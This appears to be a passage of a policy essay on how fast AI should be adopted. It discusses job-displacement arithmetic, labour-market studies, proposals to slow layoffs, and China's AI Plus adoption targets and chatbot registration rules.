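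Gans's argument is stronger for harms that appear only when most people use AI. He gives the example of schools, where AI may make assessment harder and so discourage students, but may also provide new, personalised ways to learn. A trial in one classroom can't show what happens when every student, employer and examiner has adjusted. Staged adoption, region by region, could reveal some of these effects while a government can still change course.

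Learning from use works least well for a catastrophe that a few users could cause, because the first evidence might be the catastrophe itself. In the model, an absence of bad news is also evidence of safety, which is reasonable only if somebody is looking for harm and the harm appears fairly quickly. Lonely teenagers' dependence on a chatbot, for example, may not show up in any statistics for years.

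Both kinds of learning and both kinds of reversibility mattered for ChatGPT in 2023. The March breach came to light while people were using the service, and OpenAI switched off Italian access overnight. Removing someone's personal data from a model that has trained on it is much harder. Gans's model therefore supports letting people use a chatbot while regulators look for problems, and Acemoglu and Lensman's supports more caution about the data used to train it. The Garante first suspended everything, but most of its nine measures concerned the data. It also used the four weeks to get specific changes. If nobody tests or fixes anything during a delay, people go without the benefits of the service and regulators learn very little.

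### What later adoption could cost poorer countries

The benefit, b, may be much larger than any study of Italy could show. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, estimates in *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) what 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China would lose if AI transformed their economies later than those of rich countries. It values each year of faster adoption at $42.6 trillion in today's money, more than a third of the world's annual output. Its usual method of comparing income gains with lives saved values those income gains as highly as saving about 115 million lives.

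The estimate comes from a model in which machines take over a growing share of all tasks. In its central scenario:

- Rich countries go from today's level of automation to the maximum in 15 years.
- A fully automated economy grows by 18% a year.
- Poorer countries follow the same path ten years later.

After 25 years, average income in the poorer countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag.

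The lag follows from something like the break-even rule. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but not one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who costs $2,000. If machines cost ten times as much relative to labour in a poor country as in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, automation starts saving money there about ten years later (3 × log₂10). Poor countries also have more expensive loans, less reliable electricity and fewer of the office jobs that AI can automate first. The ten-year figure is partly a judgement based on earlier technologies. The internet reached poor countries about six years after rich ones, but smartphones took around 15 years to reach half of Sub-Saharan Africa.

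The assumption about growth matters most. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to annual growth, and that its main point becomes "much less important" if robots can't automate most physical work. It cites an International Monetary Fund scenario of high adoption in which AI raises Sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over ten years. If that applied to all 5.4 billion people, and the gain built up evenly and then stopped growing, a year's delay would cost them roughly $0.7 trillion, about one-sixtieth of $42.6 trillion.

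Most of the lag in the model comes from poverty, so governments could shorten it with cheaper finance, better electricity supplies or training, without relaxing any safety rule. But regulation in rich countries could matter too, because poorer countries in the model follow the same path later. A rule that delayed automation in rich countries by a year would also delay it in poor ones, unless the lag shrank. Coefficient Giving thinks strict rules in rich countries might shrink it, though not by enough to overcome the other obstacles.

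Even the larger estimate does not show that faster adoption is right, because it leaves out the damage AI might do. In Gans's model, multiplying both b and d by a thousand makes every number in the table a thousand times larger but changes none of the choices. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows in proportion to the gains. If they are right, AI that could make Malawi rich within a generation could also do far more harm there, and the case for testing it first would be as strong as before. If instead the possible damage stays the same while the gains grow, the case for delay gets weaker.

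## Proposals to slow job losses from AI

Job loss depends more on the speed of adoption than any other harm from AI does. If AI takes on 40% of the work in an occupation over twenty years, most of the surplus workers will leave through retirement, but if it does so over three years, most of them will have to find other work.

### Twenty years or three

In an average month of 2024, 2.1% of American employees quit and employers laid off or discharged 1.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025). Another 0.2% left for other reasons, mostly retirement, disability and death. Suppose AI removes the need for 40,000 of an occupation's 100,000 workers, nobody new joins, and 0.2% leave each month for those other reasons.

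| Time the change takes | Leave through retirement, disability or death | Must find other work | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 38,200 | 1,800 | 90 |
| 10 years | 21,400 | 18,600 | 1,900 |
| 5 years | 11,300 | 28,700 | 5,700 |
| 3 years | 7,000 | 33,000 | 11,000 |

About 120 times as many people a year have to find other work if the same change takes three years instead of twenty. The 0.2% rate is rounded, which affects the slow case most. If the true rate were 0.15%, nearly 10,000 people would have to find other work over the twenty years, but the three-year figure would hardly change.

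Retraining could easily help 90 people a year, but not 11,000. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* combines 56 randomised American studies and finds that offering someone a training place raises their chance of employment by two to three percentage points. If all 33,000 people got an offer, 660 to 990 more of them would have jobs.

A single firm can shrink much faster without layoffs, because people also quit. At the 2024 rates, a firm that stopped hiring would be 40% smaller within 22 months. But many people who quit go to a similar job elsewhere, and they would stay if every employer in the occupation stopped hiring at once.

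The economy normally absorbs many job losses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) counted 1.7 million layoffs and 5.1 million hires in July 2026. An extra 11,000 people a year is trivial by comparison if other occupations are hiring. The danger is that AI could shrink many occupations at the same time.

Shrinking an occupation slowly works only because nobody new joins, so it still harms the young people who would have entered it.

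### Evidence on jobs by late 2026

Researchers have also found the clearest signs of an effect among young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records of millions of American workers through June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to replace their own work on a task, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mostly as an aid.

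The researchers call these facts early indicators and do not claim that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

European data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026) found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as others. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from Germany's ifo Institute, reports falling employment among career starters in exposed occupations but stable employment overall.

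Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment. They used the US government's monthly household survey to compare recent graduates in the summer of 2026 with those in the previous four summers, with older graduates, and with young people who had no degree. The result held for every comparison, even when they counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

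Both American results can be right. If a graduate fails to get a programming job and works in a café instead, employment in an exposed occupation falls but unemployment does not rise. The household survey also includes relatively few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment.

A third study suggests that some of the apparent damage to junior employment reflects growth in senior jobs. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) used job advertisements to identify companies that had adopted AI, then compared those companies' foreign branches with similar branches of other companies in 41 countries. The junior share of the workforce fell, mainly because the branches employed more senior staff, while the number of junior staff fell little.

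AI has probably made some first jobs harder to get without yet reducing overall employment. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's economist, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect on the American labour market in July. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had warned that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

### Anthropic's three tiers

That warning comes from the June 2026 essay in which Amodei also proposed testing models before release. He wants policy to gain time by slowing job loss and supporting the people it affects. He would readily accept some economic inefficiency to do this, since he expects growth from AI to make up for it.

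Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework for the United States alongside the essay. The framework sets out responses for three levels of unemployment: about 5%, about 10%, and higher than any past peak. These levels measure one possible effect of AI, rather than what it can do or how many people use it.

| Proposal | Unemployment level | Effect on AI adoption | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|---|
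| Better statistics and company reporting | Any | None directly | None directly |
| Wage insurance | About 5% | Little | Cushions lower pay |
| Tax credits for keeping staff | About 5% | May speed it up | Slows layoffs |
| Longer unemployment benefits | About 10% | Little | Cushions job loss |
| Limits on how fast firms displace workers | About 10% | Slows it | Slows layoffs |
| Levies on AI use | Above past peaks | Slows it somewhat | Could pay for income support |
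| Universal basic income | Above past peaks | Little | Replaces lost pay |

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a worse-paid one. If a bookkeeper who earned $60,000 finds a job at $45,000, a scheme that covered half the gap would pay her $7,500 a year for a limited time. This gives her a reason to take the job and start learning it. The framework cites an American study in which such payments raised employment enough to cover their own cost, because the government paid less in unemployment benefits and collected more income tax. It also cites less encouraging results from Canada and Germany.

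The tax credits would go to companies that adopt AI and move their existing staff into substantially different roles. Because only companies that adopt AI would qualify, the credits could speed up adoption while slowing layoffs. They would also pay some companies for what they would have done anyway. Anthropic acknowledges that such credits can attract fraud and keep weak firms in business. American tax law currently favors spending on AI over spending on training. An Anthropic review of policy ideas cites Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, who points out that firms can deduct the cost of AI systems immediately but face many restrictions when they deduct the cost of training.

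Only the limits on displacement would directly require firms to slow job losses. Anthropic would support them if disruption exceeded the economy's ability to adapt, at roughly 10% unemployment. It insists that they apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose customers to its competitors. It does not explain what the limits would be.

A trigger at 10% unemployment is late, because the rate was 4% in November and about ten million more Americans would be out of work before the limits began. The unemployment rate can also mislead. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment fell anyway, because 178,000 people left the labour force. One economist called the jobs report "awesomely strong", while others were alarmed.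 Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages and labour force participation, but it attaches no response to them. Hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI would give an earlier signal, if officials could agree on how to measure it.

The late trigger also suits Anthropic, which sells AI, because it would cost the company nothing today. But few companies volunteer for limits on their customers. Anthropic has also offered to pay higher taxes and has committed $350 million to economic research and a fellowship programme.

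Some of the early measures could do harm if job losses turned out to be permanent. Wage insurance and retention credits help only people who have jobs, and Anthropic expects to phase out some of these measures if there is no longer enough work for everyone.

### When slower automation is efficient

Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that slowing automation can make the economy more efficient, so even a government that doesn't care about equality could have reason to do it. Economists usually treat a tax on automation as trading some output for more equality.

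The argument depends on workers having trouble borrowing. When a firm automates an occupation, wages there fall. Workers can move to another occupation, but they have to wait for an opening, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and lose some of the value of their skills. Their income is therefore lowest at first and later partly recovers. They would like to borrow against that later income, but banks rarely lend to people between jobs.

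Suppose a displaced bookkeeper would give up $1.50 next year for an extra dollar today. The firm that automated her work can borrow at 5%, so it would lend a dollar today for anything above $1.05 next year. Both would gain if the firm lent her a dollar and she repaid $1.20 next year, but no market offers them that loan. Automating later has a similar effect to the loan because it gives her more income when she most needs it. The firm ignores this when deciding how fast to automate, so it automates too fast.

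Beraja and Zorzi fitted a larger version of the model to American data, including wages by occupation since 1980:

- Without a tax, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years. At the best speed it takes 22.
- The tax that achieves this starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade, and falls to roughly zero by year 25.
- Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption. Other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%.
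- The overall gain is 0.20%.

For someone who spends $50,000 a year, 0.80% is $400 and 0.20% is $100. These sums are modest and depend heavily on the details of the model. The 2022 version of the paper estimated the overall gain at 4%, twenty times the 0.20% figure.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning are less favourable to such taxes. They ask how heavily a government that already has an income tax should tax robots to reduce inequality. Their answer, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*, is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. Werning had thought the tax might be large. Their paper also shows that the best tax may shrink as automation spreads, even while inequality grows, and that technological progress remains welcome.

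The two results conflict less than they seem to. Beraja and Zorzi's case for a temporary tax depends on the slow and costly search for a new occupation, and on workers' inability to borrow enough while they search. They point out that earlier work, including Costinot and Werning's, leaves out this search. In *Optimal Gradualism* (2024), Lehr and Restrepo also favour temporary taxes on automation and imports, and conclude that Colombia should have opened its economy to trade more gradually in 1990. All these economists would let automation go ahead, and both estimates of the tax are in single digits.

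It is hard to know how far either estimate applies to AI. If AI displaced people much faster than earlier automation did, more of them would run out of savings at once, and slowing AI down would probably be worth more. But programmers and financial analysts tend to have more savings than factory workers, which weakens the case for slowing it down.

A small tax might not slow AI much. A robot can cost a large share of the wages it saves, so a 7% tax may change a firm's decision to buy one. The same tax on a $20-a-month chatbot is $1.40. If the chatbot does $1,000 worth of work a month, it would still be worth buying at $200. A government that wanted to slow its use would need a much heavier tax or a direct rule about who may do the work.

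### Rules that keep work for people

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since 1 August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. These professionals may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. It may also handle appointments, billing and notes, but the client must consent in writing if the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

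The Act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, and it does not mention employment, but the trade publication MeriTalk SLG reports that preserving jobs in mental health care was also an aim. Protecting patients is a better reason for the Act than protecting jobs. Anthropic's framework lists healthcare among the fields that are short of workers, so therapists are not the workers who most need job protection, and people who can't find or afford a therapist may lose an alternative.

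The rule has no capability threshold and no adoption threshold. It would apply equally to a chatbot that gave dangerous advice and to one that outperformed most therapists. Unlike California's rules for driverless cars, it has no stages through which a developer could earn permission. The Act exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, but it is unclear from the text whether that exemption covers a general chatbot that a lonely person confides in.

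Chinese courts have protected workers from dismissal over AI, rather than protecting their tasks from automation. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract when a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes it impossible to carry out. In three cases, employers argued that AI was such a change, and lost.

The first case concerned a man named Liu, who had collected map data by hand for years. His company switched to automated collection in 2024, closed his department and dismissed him. Huanqiu's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确* (2025) reports that the Beijing arbitration commission said a major change has to be unforeseeable and beyond the employer's control, such as a natural disaster or a new law that forces a factory to move. The commission reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive, so it could not pass the risk on to Liu. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) adds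 that he had claimed twice the normal severance pay, and that the company went to court after losing.

Hangzhou's intermediate court upheld a ruling for a senior technology worker named Zhou. According to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), his employer had offered him another position, but the court did not consider the offer reasonable because the pay cut was so large. Guangzhou's intermediate court ruled for a worker named Wei in a similar case. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) reports that the company had paid Wei 41,000 yuan ($6,000) in severance and had to pay 35,000 yuan more. The judge added that companies should offer retraining or another position before they end a contract.

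Under these rulings, companies can still use AI, but dismissing someone because of it becomes more expensive, which adds a set-up cost under the break-even rule. If AI replaces a worker who costs 10,000 yuan a month, an extra 35,000 yuan in dismissal costs delays the saving by three and a half months. This slows replacement only slightly, which fits the government's push for industry to adopt AI quickly.

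The rulings protect people who already have a job. A company can avoid such a case by not hiring, and the harm then falls on young people, as it seems to in America and France.

### Spreading AI first

Critics of all these measures think governments should speed up the spread of AI. City Journal's *AI Policy Should Focus on Diffusion, Not Redistribution* argues that taxes and job protections would discourage investment and leave less to share. It cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could raise world output by about 7% over a decade. It also argues that how to divide the gains becomes important only after AI has spread.

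*AI's Labor Impact Will Emerge from the Institutions that Govern Its Use* (Stout, 2025) adds that AI often helps the least experienced workers most. In one large company, an AI assistant raised productivity by 14% on average, and by more among novices. If so, slowing adoption could hold back the people it is meant to protect, although making novices better at their work does not guarantee that anyone will hire them.

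The usual reply is that a gain in total income does not by itself compensate the people who lose from it. Suppose 100 workers earn $60,000 each and AI raises their combined income by 7%, or $420,000. If five of them lose $25,000 each, the other 95 gain $545,000 in total. The winners could cover the losses with less than a quarter of their gains, but nothing in the market makes them do so.

America's experience with Chinese imports suggests that they might not. Stout cites research by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, who found that wages and workforce participation stayed low in the affected areas for more than a decade. Stout blames weak retraining, thin safety nets and people's reluctance to move, rather than trade itself. He may well be right, but the country would still have many of those weaknesses when AI arrived.

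City Journal's order of events, in which help comes after AI has spread, is also hard on displaced workers. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, these workers need money most in the first years, before much of the growth has arrived, so the help would come too late for many of them.

The same model supports the critics in one respect. If the government could give displaced workers enough money to get through the transition, it would have no efficiency reason to slow automation. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that payments worth about $20,000 to the average worker whose job is automated would do as much for these workers as the best tax. The total would be orders of magnitude more than the United States budgets for workers who lose their jobs to trade. The case for slowing AI's spread is therefore stronger if the government won't pay that much.

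Paying benefits also takes preparation. During the pandemic, many American states took months to start emergency extensions of unemployment benefits because they still ran the programme on outdated computer systems.

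## China's targets for AI adoption

China's central government wants nearly everyone to use AI, and in August 2025 it set national adoption targets for 2027 and 2030. Chinese courts, however, have made it more expensive to dismiss a worker because of AI.

### The AI Plus plan

The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, set out its targets for AI adoption in *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually called AI Plus. The plan names six fields for AI: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. Uses range from crop breeding to companionship for the elderly. The target adoption rate for "new generation" smart devices and AI agents (software that carries out tasks for its users) is more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The goal for 2035 is an "intelligent economy," with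 no figure given.

### What the 70% counts

The plan lists some of the devices it covers, including connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home appliances and wearables. It is much less clear what the 70% is a percentage of. *Intelligent everything*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, points out that there is no guidance on how to measure the 70%.

Commentators have read the target differently. Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* calls it a "usage rate". *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025), from the state broadcaster CGTN, leaves out agents. The State Council's Chinese text (国务院, 2025) has the word 等 ("and so on") after "agents", so the list of things to count is open-ended.

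Whether China meets the target could depend on these differences. In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, 65 own an AI phone, 30 used its AI functions last month, and 40 use an agent. AI phones made up 45 of the last 50 phones sold there.

| What the rate might mean | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of new phones that are AI phones | 90% |
| Adults who own an AI phone | 65% |
| Adults who used its AI functions last month | 30% |
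| Adults with an AI phone, an agent or both | 65% to 100% |
| Adults with both | 5% to 40% |

The town has already reached the 2030 level by one measure but is less than halfway to the 2027 level by another. A measure based on sales or ownership would rise even without any policy, because people replace old phones and most new ones will soon have AI functions.

The 2026 national standard series GB/Z 177 defines AI devices, grades them by how intelligent they are and sets out how to test them, according to 赛迪研究院, a research institute under the industry ministry. Officials can use it to agree on which phones count as AI devices, but they still have to choose whether to measure adoption by sales, owners or users.

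Local governments have set their own targets. Chongqing promised in *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (重庆市人民政府办公厅, 2025) to pass 70% adoption by 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and 80% by 2027. In July 2026, the city published its five-year plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (重庆市人民政府, 2026), which aims for 90% by 2030 but gives a dash instead of a 2025 baseline. The city says it will build a system to monitor such indicators, in line with national arrangements.

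### How the government encourages adoption

In August 2026, an industry ministry official said that firms should be able to get AI, afford it and use it well (央视网, *筑牢技术底座 “人工智能+”加出新速度、新高度、新成效催生经济新增长点*, 2026). Most of the government's measures lower one of the costs that determine a firm's break-even point.

Local subsidies lower the cost of adopting AI. Chongqing gives firms vouchers for computing power and is considering vouchers for tokens. It also encourages its districts to offer cheap or free office space to one-person companies that rely on AI.

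National pilot bases make AI cheaper to set up by providing shared computing power, models and data, so that each factory doesn't have to solve the same problems alone. The planning agency is building them for manufacturing, energy, transport and health, according to 第一财经's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026). It wants to start with dangerous or exhausting work, such as mining and emergency rescue. This order is sensible because each use has a large benefit and few people will want to keep doing the job the old way.

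The State Council also wants public purchasing to support AI. For state-owned investment, it promises better ways to evaluate AI projects and manage their risks, along with more tolerance of failed trials. This tolerance could matter as much as money, because managers of state firms have little reason to try something new if a failure will count against them. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, a later plan translated by CSET, calls for 1,000 enterprises to serve as examples for others and sets a goal of getting three to five general-purpose AI models into deep use in manufacturing.

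Support for open models makes AI cheaper for everyone, including people abroad. AI Plus encourages universities to count contributions to open-source projects towards students' degrees and to recognise them as academic achievements. *强基础、拓应用，人工智能如何打开发展新空间* (赵 and 周, 2026) reports that people had downloaded China's open models more than 10 billion times by August 2026. Downloads show how far the capability has proliferated, but they are a poor measure of use because one engineer may download the same model many times while testing it.

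### Progress by late 2026

The most widely quoted figure comes from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that surveys internet use. *报告显示我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (申, 2026) reports that more than 700 million people used generative AI in the first half of 2026, an adoption rate of just over 50%. CNNIC's figures for June 2025 were 515 million and 36.5%. The rate must be a share of the whole population, since 700 million is half of China's population of 1.4 billion. As a share of internet users, it would be over 60%.

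This growth is fast, but it doesn't measure progress towards the 70% target. Someone who asks a chatbot a question on an old phone counts as a user of generative AI but has no new-generation device and, in most cases, no agent. About 76% of users ask AI questions, while only 32.5% use it for work summaries, minutes or slides. CNNIC also found that 38.7% of internet users had bought a smart device online in the previous six months. That figure is closer to what the target covers, but it counts only purchases in those six months and includes devices that may not qualify.

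Official figures also agree with one another less than they seem to. The industry ministry announced in November that adoption had passed 50%, according to 新浪财经's *目前我国生成式人工智能产品应用普及率已超50%* (2026), but it was citing the same CNNIC survey, so the announcement adds no independent evidence. Three weeks earlier, 欧阳's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模超6亿人 日均词元调用量达140万亿* (2026) had reported a lower figure, over 600 million users, from another official report, released at a conference in Wuzhen. That figure may be lower only because it is older.

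The Wuzhen report also put China's use at 140 trillion tokens a day. That is about 233,000 tokens for each of 600 million people, roughly the length of a long novel. Few people read that much chatbot output every day, so most of these tokens probably come from businesses and from software that calls a model automatically. Token counts may be a good guide to the load on data centres, but they are a poor guide to how many people use AI.

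More than 30% of Chinese manufacturers above the official size threshold of 20 million yuan (about $3 million) in annual revenue use AI. A factory that uses AI in one inspection camera may count the same as one that runs its whole production line with AI. American surveys have similar weaknesses, but the US has no national adoption target. Chinese officials who have promised 70% adoption have a reason to prefer whichever definition gives the higher number.

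### How a chatbot gets registered

The same government requires companies to register generative AI services before they offer them to the public. The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, and a technical document of 2024 that sets out the tests. The process has five steps:

1. The company checks whether it needs to register. The rules cover services for the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots. A firm that uses a model only internally is exempt.
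2. It tests its data and its model. It must reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It then puts at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones.
3. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, together with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its user agreement.
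4. The provincial office reviews the application and tests the service, then passes the case to the national regulator.
5. If the regulator approves, it publishes the service's name and registration number, and the company can launch. A company whose app merely calls a model that is already registered goes through a simpler local procedure.

The tests cover harms such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. They also cover political speech, including anything the authorities think undermines the state or "core socialist values", so a high pass rate partly reflects censorship.

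Registration doesn't depend on a model's capability or its number of users. A start-up with its own model needs approval even if it has no customers, while a steelworks can run a much more powerful model internally without approval. This lets the government speed up adoption in industry while controlling what chatbots tell the public. The limit on refusing legitimate questions also protects adoption, because a chatbot could otherwise be made safe by refusing every question, which would make it useless.

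Chongqing's five-year plan is stricter about content than about adoption. It labels the 90% adoption target "expected". The only two indicators it labels "binding" are a maximum of 5% illegal content in training data and a minimum of 90% acceptable output. Both figures match those in the registration tests.

Registration does not seem to have kept AI from spreading, although nobody knows how fast it would have spread otherwise. *7亿用户之后* (2026), in the telecommunications trade newspaper 人民邮电报, reports that seven on-device AI services for phones completed registration in July and three more in September. But registration applies to services, so it cannot control what people abroad do with an open Chinese model they have downloaded.

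### Labels and a promised law

Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with both a visible notice for people and hidden data in the file for platforms to detect. This rule addresses a harm that grows with use, since people have more reason to doubt any video as fakes become more common. The labels help least against deliberate fraud, because a swindler can crop out the notice and remove the hidden data by recording the screen.

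The authorities therefore also police what people post. 人民邮电报 reported that by September 2026 a campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.6 million items and penalised 49,000 accounts. In the first half of the year, police handled over 170 cases of rumours made with AI tools. These totals measure enforcement activity and cannot show whether deception became rarer.

China still has no national law devoted to AI. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive one. 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that she also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems. 凤凰网 adds that companies would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and flaws. They would also get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where they could test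 products under supervision. The government would monitor AI's effect on jobs.

Standards for the whole life cycle could cover training, which would fill a gap for powerful models that never become public services. It is too early to say whether they will include a capability threshold. The announcement repeated an earlier one. 钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* had reported on 31 July that the same agency promised to speed up an AI law.

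### Jeffrey Ding's case for diffusion

The best-known argument for a strategy like AI Plus comes from the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers raise productivity in many industries over several decades, so the largest gains go to the country that spreads them most widely. He disputes the common view that a country gets ahead by inventing a new technology first and dominating the industry that makes it.

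Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. Britain pulled ahead in the first largely because it had many mechanics who could put iron machinery to use across its economy. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead of Japan in the late twentieth century because computers spread more widely through American industry. Many people had expected Japan to overtake the United States because it excelled at consumer electronics and memory chips.

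In each case he gives much of the credit to education that produced many ordinary engineers, rather than a few brilliant inventors. He also compares countries statistically and finds that those with better training in software engineering tended to adopt computers more widely.

Three cases is a small sample, and rich countries can afford both more engineers and more machines, so it is hard to separate cause from effect. But Ding's account explains why several countries that led in glamorous industries never became the leading economy, and the rival view doesn't. He also thought that China was weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it. AI Plus tries to correct that weakness, whether or not Ding's work influenced it.

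The main objection to applying this to AI is that earlier technologies were of little use in inventing their successors. If AI speeds up AI research, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests it already does, a small lead could grow before the rest of the economy adopts the technology. A leader could also gain a military advantage from a model with very few users, as Mythos Preview's hacking skills suggest.

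The strength of this objection depends on the size of the lead and what a country wants to do with it. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open models are about eight months behind the frontier. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, frontier models can complete tasks nearly five times as long. That could be decisive in cyberwarfare or AI research. It matters much less in most of the economy, where businesses are more like a furniture factory that needs five years to reorganise.

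A country that relies on foreign models can also lose access to them, as the June suspension of Anthropic's newest models showed. Diffusion therefore requires some domestic capability, or at least model files that nobody can take back.

### What a use target misses

Ding's theory supports wide use of AI, but it gives little support to a target for devices. The engineers he describes mattered because they could adapt a technology to specific tasks. Someone who buys an AI phone and uses it to edit holiday photographs raises the adoption rate without learning to adapt the technology.

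People can also use AI every day without being better off. The translator whose clients now use chatbots would count towards the 70% even though AI has cut her income. So would a clerk whose manager makes him draft every memo with an agent and then rewrite it.

A target can also push money towards uses that are easy to count. Suppose an official has 10 million yuan to spend. She could give away 10,000 pairs of AI glasses, each worth 100 yuan a year to its user, or install a hospital system that saves each of 400 doctors time worth 20,000 yuan a year. The hospital system would produce 8 million yuan of benefit a year, compared with 1 million for the glasses. But the glasses would add 10,000 users and the hospital system only 400, so an official whose promotion depends on the adoption rate will buy the glasses.

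Some of China's smaller programmes already reward results that are easy to count. In *国家人工智能应用中试基地（移动终端方向）“揭榜挂帅”项目申报指南*, the national pilot base for mobile devices invites companies to develop AI glasses. A successful project must deliver at least 25 prototypes with at least four functions by the end of 2026. These requirements are reasonable for an early prototype, but a company could meet them even if nobody wanted to wear the glasses.

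A crude target still has some merit. It gives thousands of officials and suppliers the same thing to prepare for at the same time, and some people discover that AI is useful only after trying it with a subsidy. A better measure would be the share of subsidised users who keep paying once the subsidy ends. If a small factory renews at full price, its owner at least believes that AI is worth the cost. The government could collect this figure from its own voucher schemes, though the share would probably be well below 70%.
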